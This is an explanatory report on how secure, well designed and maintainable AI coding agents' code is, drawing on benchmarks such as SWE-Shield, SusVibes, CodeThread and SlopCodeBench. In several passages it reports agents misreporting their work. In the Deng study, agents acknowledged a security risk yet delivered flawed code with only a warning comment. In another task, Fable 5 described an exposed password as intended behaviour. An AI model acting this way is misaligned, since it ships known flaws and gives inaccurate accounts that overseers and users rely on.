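Kimi K3 used the YAML library's default parser, which acts on the tags. Its work was otherwise thorough. It compiled the whole project and wrote its own tests, which revealed that a corrupt archive would count as a successful import with no entries. It fixed that fault and extended its tests to 33 checks, all of which passed.

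The code then passed all 14 hidden functional tests and failed all four security tests. Three of these tests uploaded malicious tags that created a file on the server. The fourth made the server contact an address that the testers controlled. Kimi K3 had checked valid and damaged archives but no malicious ones.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the problem by using the library's restricted parser, `SafeConstructor`, which rejects the tags. Their code passed both suites. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 made the same mistake as Kimi K3, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's code did not compile.

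### Local defences and unstated policies

The six models' combined joint rates differ sharply by type of weakness:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Vulnerabilities | Passes both suites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program uses memory outside the area meant for its data, or after releasing it | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | A crafted file name or upload reaches a place it should not | 24 | 24.3% |
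| Injection | An outsider's text runs as a command or as code | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialization | Loading data creates objects that an attacker chose | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | Someone can see or do what they have no right to | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | The program accepts harmful or excessive input | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | An outsider makes the server fetch something that the outsider should not reach | 7 | 2.4% |
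| Information exposure | The program reveals data that it should withhold | 8 | 0.7% |

Wu and colleagues explain this order by where the defence comes from. For many memory flaws, the only defence needed is a local check that a careful programmer adds anyway. In a task from the image library libheif, the code follows a possibly empty list of references. Five of the six models handled the empty list as a normal part of writing the loop. GPT-5.6 Sol's code read the first entry without checking that there was one, so malformed images crashed the program.

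To avoid the weaknesses at the bottom of the table, an agent usually has to apply a policy that is not in the request. LocalAI, a program for running AI models, can install a model from an address that a user supplies. If the address points to a file on the server's disk, the server should read only files in the models folder. None of the six agents included that restriction, so the security tests could read system files, even though the code from five of the agents passed all 12 functional tests.

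In another task, all six agents wrote code that printed a password along with the rest of the program's settings, including in reports that users publish. They treated the password like the neighbouring settings, none of which needed the same secrecy. Fable 5 ran the program and reported the exposed settings as intended behaviour. The task description said that this group of settings appears in the output and did not exempt the password, so the request is arguably as much to blame as the agents.

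The agents succeeded in just 4 of 270 attempts involving server-side request forgery and information exposure, though these results rest on only 15 vulnerabilities. Results for the type of flaw in the invoice endpoint, where changing a number opens another customer's record, fall between the extremes. Across seven such vulnerabilities, 98.4% of attempts worked and 19.8% were also secure.

### Different models secure different tasks

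At least one of the six models passed both suites on 198 of the 450 tasks (44.0%), while Fable 5 by itself passed both on 113. All six models produced a secure solution for only 19 tasks, and exactly one model did for 62. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same total, but Fable 5 secured 19 tasks that no other model did, and GPT-5.6 Sol secured 18.

An overseer could not reach that 44% just by collecting six solutions to each task. The figure counts a task as secured if any of the six solutions passed the hidden security tests, and an overseer without those tests would still have to identify the secure one. Some of the difference between 25.1% and 44.0% may also come from having six attempts at each task instead of one, since a single model might secure more tasks with six attempts too. No model secured the other 252 tasks.

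### Why 25% is not the rate for ordinary code

Every task in the benchmark comes from a place where real software contained a vulnerability. Wu and colleagues selected cases from public records, favouring those in large projects whose repairs touched many files and lines. These choices make the test demanding, but they make the 25% figure a poor guide to how often an agent's ordinary work is secure. The figure also does not show that agents are worse than people, since the original human code contained the vulnerability in every case.

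The earlier benchmark SusVibes, first published in December 2025, used a similar method. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, drew its 186 tasks from Python projects where programmers had once written a vulnerable feature. Vibe coding means building software by describing it in words and accepting the code with little review. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in an agent framework called SWE-agent, produced the highest share of working solutions, at 57.0%, and 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure. The highest share of solutions that were both working and secure, for any combination of model and framework, was 12.9%.

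One of the agent's vulnerable solutions returned the same output as the secure version, so a test that compares only outputs cannot detect the flaw. The task was to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a framework for building websites. If an account has no usable password, the secure version does extra work so that the reply takes the usual time. The agent's version replied at once, so an attacker could time the replies to work out which usernames exist.

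Some security tests require implementation details that an agent is very unlikely to guess. Endor Labs, a security company that runs its own leaderboard on these tasks, excludes the small set of tasks with such tests.

Agents have reached much higher rates on other sets of tasks. On *SecRepoBench*, where agents complete code inside a partly written feature, OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-5 reached joint rates of 53.5% and 51.3%.

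In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, published by Amplifying, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked the two agents to build the same web application, with features such as login, file uploads and search. They specified the features but not the security settings, and then ran 33 attacks. They report that Claude Code met 84.7% of the main security requirements and Codex 83.3%. The choice of web framework mattered more than the choice of agent, with scores of 92–96% on FastAPI and 73–75% on Next.js. These percentages count individual requirements, so an application that meets 84% of 25 requirements still fails four.

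### Flaws in applications that people already use

Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for flaws in software already online. They found 9,041 open-source applications on GitHub in which AI, mostly Claude Code or the app builder Lovable, had written at least 90% of the code. They randomly chose 200 of the 984 publicly accessible web applications. AI auditors produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws, many of them duplicates. After automated filtering, the researchers checked what remained by hand and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities.

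Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one vulnerability, and the researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical in severity. Access control was the most common problem, affecting 64% of the applications. The sample covers open-source web applications, and the study shows that applications like these often have serious flaws. Because it has no comparison group written by people, it does not show that AI made them less secure than human programmers would have.

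The researchers traced 55.5% of the vulnerabilities to necessary security rules that nobody had stated. Other causes included work that the agent had started but not finished. In one application, an agent added a key check to new parts of the server but left 11 older entry points without it. In another, the login code contained a note to add password checking later. Nobody did, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in.

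Deng and colleagues then recreated the circumstances behind 70 of the vulnerabilities and had agents repeat the work. They ran each case three times with each of eight combinations of model, instructions and tools. The vulnerability returned in 434 of 1,680 runs (26%). In 90 of those 434 runs (21%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk and still delivered the flawed code, often with a warning or comment instead of a repair. More security knowledge would not have been enough in those 90 runs, because the agent already knew about the risk.

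The results also varied by chance. In 22% of the combinations of vulnerability and setup, three identical runs did not all give the same result, so one secure attempt is weak evidence that an agent will avoid the flaw next time.

### What to state

A general request for security can make a model's code much more secure with little effect on whether it works. Wu and colleagues reran four models with an extra sentence asking for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, GLM-5.3's from 21.3% to 38.2%, and Qwen3.8-Max's from 22.0% to 37.6%, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose by only 1.1 points. The functional pass rates changed by about three points or less.

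Most tasks remained insecure, and the reminder hardly helped with information exposure or server-side request forgery. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models still lack knowledge of secure coding. Alternatively, a general reminder may leave out the information an agent needs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) separates capability failures, where a model cannot implement a protection, from specification failures, where it fails to identify that the task requires one. The remedy for a specification failure is to state the rule.

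Farinha tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.5 relevant requirements from a security manual for 28 web-server tasks. The number of working solutions fell from 26 to 21, while the number that both worked and resisted the attacks rose only from 17 to 18. Some solutions failed the functional tests because their code was stricter. One, for example, required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used `pass1`. A prompt that named the exact weaknesses under test produced 23 solutions that both worked and resisted the attacks. The experiment was small, and Farinha wrote the manual, but it shows that strict security rules can conflict with other requirements that nobody has stated.

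SusVibes reports a less encouraging result for an older model, Claude 4 Sonnet. The standard prompt already contained a general security reminder. Telling the model which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of solutions that passed both functional and security tests only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Asking the model to identify likely weaknesses itself raised that share to 14.5%, but cut the functional pass rate from 57.0% to 50.0%.

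The wording of a request also affects how secure the code is. When Deng and colleagues asked for production-ready code, the original vulnerability returned in 11.0% of runs, compared with 25.7% for a short, plain request. Asking the agent to review its changes made little difference, at 23.8%. A longer request with detailed technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%. The researchers suggest that agents followed those instructions literally and used less of their own judgement about security.

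It therefore seems better for an overseer to specify the required outcomes than to prescribe the code. These can include who may see each kind of data, which inputs the program must refuse, which files and addresses the server may reach, and what must never appear in logs or reports.

### What to test

Each of those rules can be tested with an attack, such as requesting a file outside the permitted folder or searching a report for a password. In *AuraForge* (2026), which generates security tests for training coding agents, one agent first writes down the property the software should have, using only public information about a vulnerability. It does not list possible defences, because naming one could make the tests check for that defence instead of the property. A second agent writes the attacks and checks that they succeed against the flawed code and fail against the repaired code. Errors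 such as a missing library or a lost connection do not count as evidence about security.

A programmer can also show the tests to the agent before it starts. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) tried this with several models, mostly small ones, in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*. The joint rate on separate, hidden tests rose by 19.3 percentage points on average, but it fell for two of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

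Code that passed every visible test sometimes failed hidden attacks of a different kind. The agent could not use feedback to fix those flaws because it never saw the failures. In one part of the study, only 21 of 110 first attempts failed a visible test and led to a revision, and those revisions produced four successful repairs. An overseer should therefore keep some kinds of attack hidden from the agent and run them only on the finished code, unless a machine-checked proof already rules them out.

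### What to inspect

Automated tools and tests miss some serious security flaws. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had an AI assistant build six web applications twice, once with a list of security requirements and once without. The list cut the number of confirmed flaws from 51 to 24, and those that remained were less severe. Only manual testing found the most serious flaw in the study.

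A reviewer with little time can start with the places where data or control passes between people and systems. The examples from deployed applications suggest checking every route to protected data, including older routes that the change did not touch. Temporary logins, unfinished security work, and repairs that make an error disappear by loosening a check also deserve attention. Deng and colleagues traced 8.4% of the vulnerabilities they found to such repairs.

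The agent's record of its work is worth searching for risks it mentioned but did not fix. Deng and colleagues recommend that the surrounding software keep the agent from finishing while such a risk remains unresolved, so that it cannot leave a warning in a comment instead of fixing the problem.

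## Design rules that no test contains

Maintainers care about how code is built as well as what it does. A design constraint is a rule about how a project's code must be built, and code that follows the project's constraints has design integrity. In the hypothetical web shop, one design constraint is that every page formats money with `format_amount`. If a page uses a copy of `format_amount` that gives the same output, no input can expose the copy, whereas an attack can expose a missing permission check.

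### Layers, errors and helpers

Many design constraints limit which parts of a program may call which others. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) specifies a small task-tracking system in which only one component, the router, may handle web requests. The services for tasks, comments and notifications may never call each other. Each service publishes events, such as a new comment, and other services can react to them. Programmers can then change one service without breaking the rest, but some features become harder to write. For example, when someone comments on a task, the system has to notify the person assigned to it. The comment service has no record of who that is, and it may not call the task service to find out. A direct call would break the rule, but it would take only a line or two of code, and a test that checked only for the notification would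 pass.

Other constraints govern how code handles errors. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for the function that locks files in Django, the web framework. The function should catch only the error that means the lock is already taken, and pass any other error to the code that called it. A coding agent's version caught every operating-system error, so it could treat a disk fault as a lock that was already taken.

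Reviewers also know of existing code that a contributor should use. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes an agent that edited the documentation of Phoenix, an open-source project. The reviewer recommended a function for evaluating data in batches that already existed in a file the agent had not changed.

### Why the rules stay unwritten

Farrag found that 6.5% of 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the matching program missed many references. Human contributors receive such comments too, and Farrag found no robust difference between the two groups. But *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) points out that people learn a project's norms through review, while agents often start a task without that history.

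Some of this knowledge has never been written down. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that a program's "theory" exists in its developers' minds and that they can't fully document it. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites Naur and a survey of 395 developers, who described their architecture documentation as mostly incomplete, informal and out of date.

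An agent may also have no sign that it lacks a rule. In an example from *PRAXIS* (2026), an agent did not know about an unwritten agreement between components and submitted well-formed code that failed every test. Those failures at least exposed the problem, but tests can't do so when the missing rule is only about how the code is built.

### A fix that Django had already withdrawn

A Django programmer can restrict the options a form offers. If the restriction involved a second database table, the same option could appear several times. Django's public record of the bug, *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield*, shows that the developers fixed this with `distinct()`, which tells the database to drop duplicate rows. They soon reverted the fix because it caused errors with some custom data types. A database has to compare rows to find duplicates, and PostgreSQL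 can't compare values of its built-in type for geometric points.

The bug then stayed open for about ten years. According to Yu and colleagues, the developers finally chose `Exists()`, which checks whether a matching row exists and so creates no duplicates. The same bug is in SWE-bench, the collection of real issues from which SWE-bench Verified comes. When Yu and colleagues gave it to Live-SWE-agent, running on Gemini 3 Pro, the agent added `distinct()` and passed all the tests.

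A test with a point field on PostgreSQL would have exposed this bug, but when a maintainer noted that no such test existed, the developer working on a new fix replied that the failure was hard to test. A design rule against making the database compare whole rows would cover this data type and others that nobody has thought to test.

### From review comments to constraints

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, SWE-Shield, to measure whether agents follow such rules. They took issues from SWE-bench Verified, where the human solutions change 13 lines on average, and from SWE-bench Pro, where they change 198. For each issue, they collected the pull request that resolved it and the 20 most similar pull requests from the same project.

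A language model read the review discussions six comments at a time and extracted each design suggestion and the reasons for it, skipping procedural requests. A further step compared the code before and after each comment to see whether the contributor had adopted the suggestion. The researchers' software then grouped similar suggestions, and a language model combined them into constraints. Each constraint describes a design problem and one or more acceptable solutions, with sample code and an explanation of when each solution applies. This process produced 10,885 constraints. Two experienced developers checked 374 of them and accepted 90.4%.

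Some of the constraints that the researchers linked to an issue came from the review of the pull request that resolved it. The researchers found others with software that compared each constraint's wording with a description of what the pull request changed. Human annotators reviewed all 2,458 proposed links and kept 1,787, which cover 495 issues in six projects.

When an agent submits a change, three language models judge it against each constraint. The verdict is "satisfied" or "violated" if at least two of them agree on it, and "neutral" otherwise. A neutral verdict usually means the constraint doesn't apply to the agent's approach. A change counts as satisfying the design if at least one constraint applies and the change satisfies every one that does. It counts as a violation if it breaks any constraint.

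### Passing the tests and keeping the rules

On the issues from SWE-bench Verified, three agents passed the tests 70% to 77% of the time but satisfied the design only 33% to 43% of the time. On the issues from SWE-bench Pro, Yu and colleagues ran four models in the same agent framework, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on both measures:

| Agent and model | Issues from | Passes tests | Keeps all applicable rules | Breaks at least one | No rule applies |
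|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi 1.5, Kimi K2 | Verified | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
| Sonar Foundation Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.7% |

The other three models passed the tests on 13% to 30% of the Pro issues and satisfied the design on roughly 40%. Model choice therefore affected test results much more than it affected design compliance.

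The satisfaction rates understate how often the agents followed the rules, because a change to which no rule applies can't count as a success. When at least one rule applied, the agents followed every applicable rule 43% to 57% of the time.

Yu and colleagues also measured whether changes that pass the tests are more likely to keep the rules. They used Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when two properties are unrelated, to 1, when knowing one is enough to know the other. For two yes-or-no properties, the formula is:

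V = √(χ² / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of changes, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the observed counts are from those expected if the properties were unrelated. V ranged from 0 to 0.12 across the seven combinations of agent and model. Lingxi had the highest value. Of its changes, 62 of the 170 that passed the tests satisfied the design (36.5%), compared with 17 of the 72 that failed (23.6%). Even that difference could be due to chance. V was below 0.07 for the other six, so their test results were almost useless for predicting whether a change followed the design rules.

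These values warrant caution for two reasons. According to the paper, the calculation leaves out neutral cases, but the published values match a calculation that counts them as failures to satisfy the design. Random errors by the judge models would also make any real connection look weaker.

### How accurate the judge is

Two human experts assessed the verdicts on 318 changes and agreed with the judge models 80.8% of the time. Yu and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, but kappa corrects for chance agreement, and with three possible verdicts, 80.8% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.71 at most. They add that at least two of the three models agreed in 95% of cases. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because three judges picking among three verdicts at random would reach such a majority 78% of the time.

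A single "violated" verdict marks the whole change as a violation, so the judge's errors can add up. If four rules apply and the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly finding each one broken, it will fail 19% of the changes that keep all four. Missed violations have the opposite effect, and Yu and colleagues don't report which error is more common. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the judge would have to be much less accurate than the human check suggests for most of the violations to be false.

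### Binding rules or preferences

A reviewer who asks for a different solution may be enforcing a firm rule or expressing a preference. SWE-Shield gives every violation the same weight. It records whether the contributor adopted a suggestion, but people often adopt suggestions that a reviewer would not have insisted on. Other projects try to separate rules from preferences. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) describes a benchmark of repository policies that marks each requirement as "must" or "should". *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) describes a system that keeps expectations that recur in reviews and drops suggestions specific to a single change.

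Some of SWE-Shield's constraints also come from the review of the same fix that the agent has to write. The human contributor may not have known about those constraints either, which would explain why a reviewer had to raise them. Yu and colleagues found that some merged human changes don't fully follow the relevant constraints, but they give no satisfaction rate for human work, so there is no human baseline like the one in METR's study of maintainers. The SWE-Shield scores are better evidence of how often an agent's first attempt would draw a design comment than of how often a maintainer would reject it.

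### Checking structure with a program

For Needle in the Repo, a benchmark published in March 2026, Zhu and colleagues wrote 21 small C++ projects, each focused on one design question. The agent gets only an ordinary request that doesn't mention the design question. Hidden functional tests check what the agent's code does, and a hidden script checks how it is built. The benchmark needs no judge model or old review comments.

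The addition task, in which 17 of 23 combinations of model and setup produced a separate function for each type of number, shows how such a script works. The script looks for a template, a single C++ definition that works for any type, and allows at most one version written for a specific type. (The paper's table gives 13 instead of 17, but its counts of such cases add up to only half of the total reported in the text.)

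A second task resembles the `format_amount` problem more closely. The project already had code to read and validate search filters, and the agent had to support a shorter syntax for them, such as `status=open`. A well-designed solution would convert the short form and pass it to the existing code. None of the 23 combinations passed both the functional and the structural checks. The structural check is a script that searches for signs of duplicated code, such as number-reading functions or repeated error messages in the wrong file. These signs don't prove duplication, so Zhu and colleagues tested each script on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses before using it.

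Across the benchmark, 239 attempts passed the functional tests, and 64 of those (27%) failed the structural check. Tasks about keeping modules independent were the hardest, with 2 successes in 46 attempts, but those failures include code that didn't work at all. The agents could not compile or run anything, which probably made the tasks harder than ordinary work. Each combination attempted each task only once, and the researchers chose the tasks to bring out such flaws, so 27% is not an estimate for everyday code.

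### Telling the agent the rules

Agents often break design rules even after being told them. Yu and colleagues gave agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their first attempts. The share of changes with a violation fell for every model but stayed above 30%. The largest drop was 6.35 percentage points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 37.15% to 30.80%. Test results got slightly better for GPT-5 and worse for the other models. In one case, the agent recognised that it should reuse existing code for finding minimum and maximum values, but its revision still sometimes used its own version.

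The agents' advice was unusually relevant because the researchers used the correct solution to help select the constraints. However, some of the remaining violations may be the judge's errors, which advice could not remove. The models are also more than a year old.

A November 2026 experiment with newer models found a much larger effect. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted defects in proposed changes to ten open-source projects and asked Claude Code to review and repair them, using three models from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.1. Some defects were visible in the code, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. Without help, each model repaired these in 14 or 15 of 15 runs, but repaired defects that broke an architecture rule in only 5 to 19 of 45. When a checking tool reported where the violation was and what the repair should achieve, the models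 succeeded in 35 to 45 of 45 runs.

Wynter's company sells the tool, and the planted violations were clearer than many review comments. But the contrast between the two kinds of defect suggests that the models could make the repairs once told what was wrong. Pointing to a specific violation probably also helps more than supplying a list of rules, which is one reason to turn written rules into automated checks.

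Agents may follow stated rules more easily in a new program than in an old one. Canedo gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same rules in five formats and had it build the task-tracking system from scratch three times with each. An automated check found no violations in the nine programs built from three of the formats, one of which was plain prose. But a judge model found that some of the programs built from prose had broken a rule to solve the notification problem, a violation the automated check had missed.

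Design rules also can't help if the agent never reads them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) reports that agents opened rule files on their own initiative in only 3.5% of runs, though those files contained rules about AI contributions, not design.

### Notes that describe a different program

Projects can avoid that problem with context files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, which agents load automatically at the start of a session. Ghimire and Damian checked whether the architecture notes in 3,602 such files match the code. The notes were usually right about where things are, and the researchers estimate that only about 2.2% of the 41,090 statements that named a file or folder were wrong.

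Rules about which code may import which were much less reliable. Of the 184 rules the researchers could check, 33 (18%) were already broken the day they were written. The true figure is probably higher, because the checker missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that seemed intact. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. One context file barred agents from importing a certain library in business code, which already imported it in 107 places.

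Such rules often describe the design a team wants rather than the one it has. An agent that reads both the rule and the code then gets contradictory guidance. Ghimire and Damian suggest experiments to find out whether it follows the rule or the code.

After the rules were written down, only 14 of 7,480 commits (recorded changes to the code) clearly broke one. The rate was 0.29% for commits that showed signs of an agent's help and 0.16% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both rates are far below those in SWE-Shield, partly because the study covers only explicit import rules. It also counts only changes already in the project's history, so reviewers may have caught other violations first.

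Ghimire and Damian recommend that developers mark which rules are goals and list the current exceptions. An agent can then tell that the 107 existing imports should be replaced, not copied.

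## Maintainability as the cost of the next change

The tax rates written into the hypothetical invoice endpoint cause no trouble until someone has to change them. Maintainability concerns how hard that change is. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) follows the international standard ISO 25010 in defining maintainability as how effectively and efficiently people can modify software to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new needs.

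Researchers measure maintainability either by applying a formula to the code, such as counting its branches, or by having someone attempt the next change and recording whether it succeeds and how much effort it takes. A formula takes a second and works on any file, while attempting a change is slow and noisy but much closer to the definition of maintainability. The two methods often give conflicting results for code written by AI.

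### Counting the paths through a function

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976, counts the independent paths through a function. For most code, there is a simple way to calculate it:

cyclomatic complexity = number of decision points + 1

The invoice function checks whether the invoice is missing, whether the customer is in Germany, and whether the customer is in France. These three decision points give it a complexity of 4, which matches the four paths through it. One path ends in a 404 code, and each of the others ends in a different tax rate. Adding a branch for Italy would raise the complexity to 5. If the agent had written the function to look up the rate in a shared table, it would have only one decision point and a complexity of 2, however many countries the shop served. The formula therefore does reflect the problem with the tax rates.

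The complexity score does not reflect the other two flaws. Replacing the agent's own formatting code with the shared `format_amount` function would leave the score at 4. Adding the missing check that the customer owns the invoice would fix a security hole but worsen the score to 5.

Other formulas include cognitive complexity, which adds a penalty for nested branches, and Halstead volume, which grows with the number of operators and values in the code. CodeHealth, a commercial score from CodeScene, starts each file at 10 points and deducts for each of more than 25 "code smells", patterns that make code harder for people to follow. Borg, who works at CodeScene, and colleagues cite their earlier studies linking poor scores to higher maintenance costs and more defects. Those links concern human developers, and different things may make code difficult for an agent.

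### The same change on human code and agent code

The CodeThread experiment tests maintainability by having an agent make the next change. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) built it from the issues and tests in existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified.

For each issue, the researchers first delete the bodies of the functions it concerns, keeping their names and parameters. A language model describes what the missing code should do, including its edge cases, and an agent writes it again. The new code must pass the tests of existing behaviour. It must also fail the tests for the issue, since otherwise the agent would already have solved the next task. This produces two versions of the code, one by people and one by an agent. The agent then tries to resolve the issue on each version, with the same instructions and tests.

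Patel and colleagues ran this with four models. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when a model built on its own code instead of human code. It covers only tasks that all four models could attempt. (The task counts for the first three benchmarks follow from the published percentages.)

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
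| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The models did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations, better in three and equally well in one. Some of these differences are tiny. On FeatBench, Claude's gain of 6.2 points comes from a single task and GPT-5's loss of 12.5 points from two. The largest drop, 13.1 points for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, comes from 34 tasks. Across all the tasks and models in the table, the average drop is about 5.5 points. But GPT-5's gains and losses cancel out exactly, so the effect does not hold for every model.

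Each model attempted each version only once, and an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with identical code. In the full results, which include tasks that only some models could attempt, the two versions led to different outcomes in 454 cases. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 64.3% of these cases and only on the agent code in the rest. Chance would produce many such differences but should split them about evenly, so it is a poor explanation for the overall advantage of human code, though it could explain many individual entries in the table.

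This noise also limits how a team could use the method. If an agent succeeds about half the time, reliably detecting a gap of 5.5 points takes roughly 1,300 attempts on each version. A team could run that many to compare two agents over many tasks, but not to decide whether to merge one pull request.

### What explained the difference

Patel and colleagues next looked for features of the code that predicted which version would lead to success, using the 405 of 454 cases that had complete data. Four standard measures of the code that the agent inherited (cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and line count) predicted almost nothing.

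Changes in how the code handled bad input and errors were a better predictor. For example, the human version might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version substitutes a default and continues. With such a change, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. A language model identified these changes, and a human check confirmed its classification in 48 of 50 cases.

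Success on the human version alone was also more likely when the agent wrote more code for the follow-on change while building on agent code. It was also more likely on easier tasks, as judged by how often the other models solved them.

Even so, the features together explained little of the variation, and most of the gap between human and agent code remains unexplained. Patel and colleagues examined 262 cases in which only the human version led to success and the agent's version behaved or worked differently. The judge model traced the failing test to that difference in 20.6% of them.

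The tests may also favour the human version. Developers wrote them for code built on their own, so a test may check for the exact error that the human version raises. An agent's version could then fail because it behaves differently, even if it is just as easy to change. The failure would still matter to a project whose other code depends on the original behaviour, but it would reflect a hidden functional difference more than a problem with readability or structure.

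### Agents that extend their own programs

CodeThread covers only one follow-on change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) covers longer sequences, in which agents start with an empty folder and repeatedly extend their own program. It has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add other languages, searches by code structure, and automatic corrections. An agent that builds the first version around Python alone may have to rewrite much of it at the second stage.

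The instructions specify only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the design and has to build on it in later stages. It never sees the tests. Each stage begins without the earlier conversation, so the agent can learn about its past decisions only from the code.

Orlanski and colleagues measure how far complexity has collected in a few large functions, which they call structural erosion. They first give each function a "mass":

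mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Here is an invented program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main` | 12 | 36 | 72 |
| `read_file` | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| `print_result` | 4 | 16 | 16 |

Only `main` is above the threshold, so erosion is 72 / 104, or 0.69. Removing two branches from `main` would lower its complexity to 10 and erosion to zero. In a small program, a minor edit can therefore change the score a lot.

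A second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

No agent completed any of the 36 problems with every test passing. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of the stages. Those tests include the ones from earlier stages, so one early mistake can count against every later stage. When only the tests for the new stage are counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages.

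Erosion rose between the first and last stages in 77% of the runs. In one program, the `main` function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, when one shared helper would have handled all seven.

### How human projects compare

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same formulas to 473 open-source Python repositories. The human projects averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, while the agents' programs averaged 0.68 and 0.44. Popularity made little difference, as hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars had an average erosion of 0.33.

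Agent code also got worse faster, with erosion rising by 0.026 per stage, compared with 0.005 between sampled versions of a human project. These steps are not equivalent, because each stage adds a substantial feature to a young program, while many of the human projects were already large. The human projects also had maintainers who could tidy the code between features, whereas the basic prompt told the agents they only needed to solve the specification.

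Better instructions made a large difference to the scores. One alternative prompt told agents to avoid very large functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and similar faults:

| Model | Erosion, basic prompt | Erosion, style rules | All tests passed, basic prompt | All tests passed, style rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
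| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

With the style rules, code from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had lower average erosion than the human projects. But the rules mostly improved the quality of the initial code. Quality then declined at about the same rate as without the rules, except for GPT-5.4, whose code improved over the course of the problems. GPT-5.5 also passed fewer stages with the rules. A second prompt, which asked for a plan before any code, lowered erosion by less and reduced the pass rate for all three models.

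More capable models do not always write code that scores better. Erosion fell among OpenAI's larger models, from 0.73 for GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 for GPT-5.5, but rose slightly among Anthropic's, from 0.70 for Opus 4.5 to 0.76 for Opus 4.7. The published results include no newer models.

It is also unclear how much the score matters to the agent making the next change. The correlation between erosion and the pass rate at the next stage was −0.018, practically zero. Line count was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.212 with the next pass rate and 0.502 with the cost of the next stage. Longer programs cost more to extend, though they also tend to come later in a problem, when the requirements are more complicated. As in CodeThread, a complexity formula only weakly predicted whether an agent would succeed.

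### What happens after merging

Real projects provide another kind of evidence, because their history records what people did with the code. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and followed the merged ones for 90 days. One outcome was whether a later commit message indicated that someone had reverted, or undone, a change:

| Author | Merged pull requests followed by a revert |
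|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| Human | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed clearly from the human rate. People choose which tasks to give each agent, so Codex may have received simpler work. The method could also count the wrong reverts, because it searched all later commits to the pull request's most-changed file.

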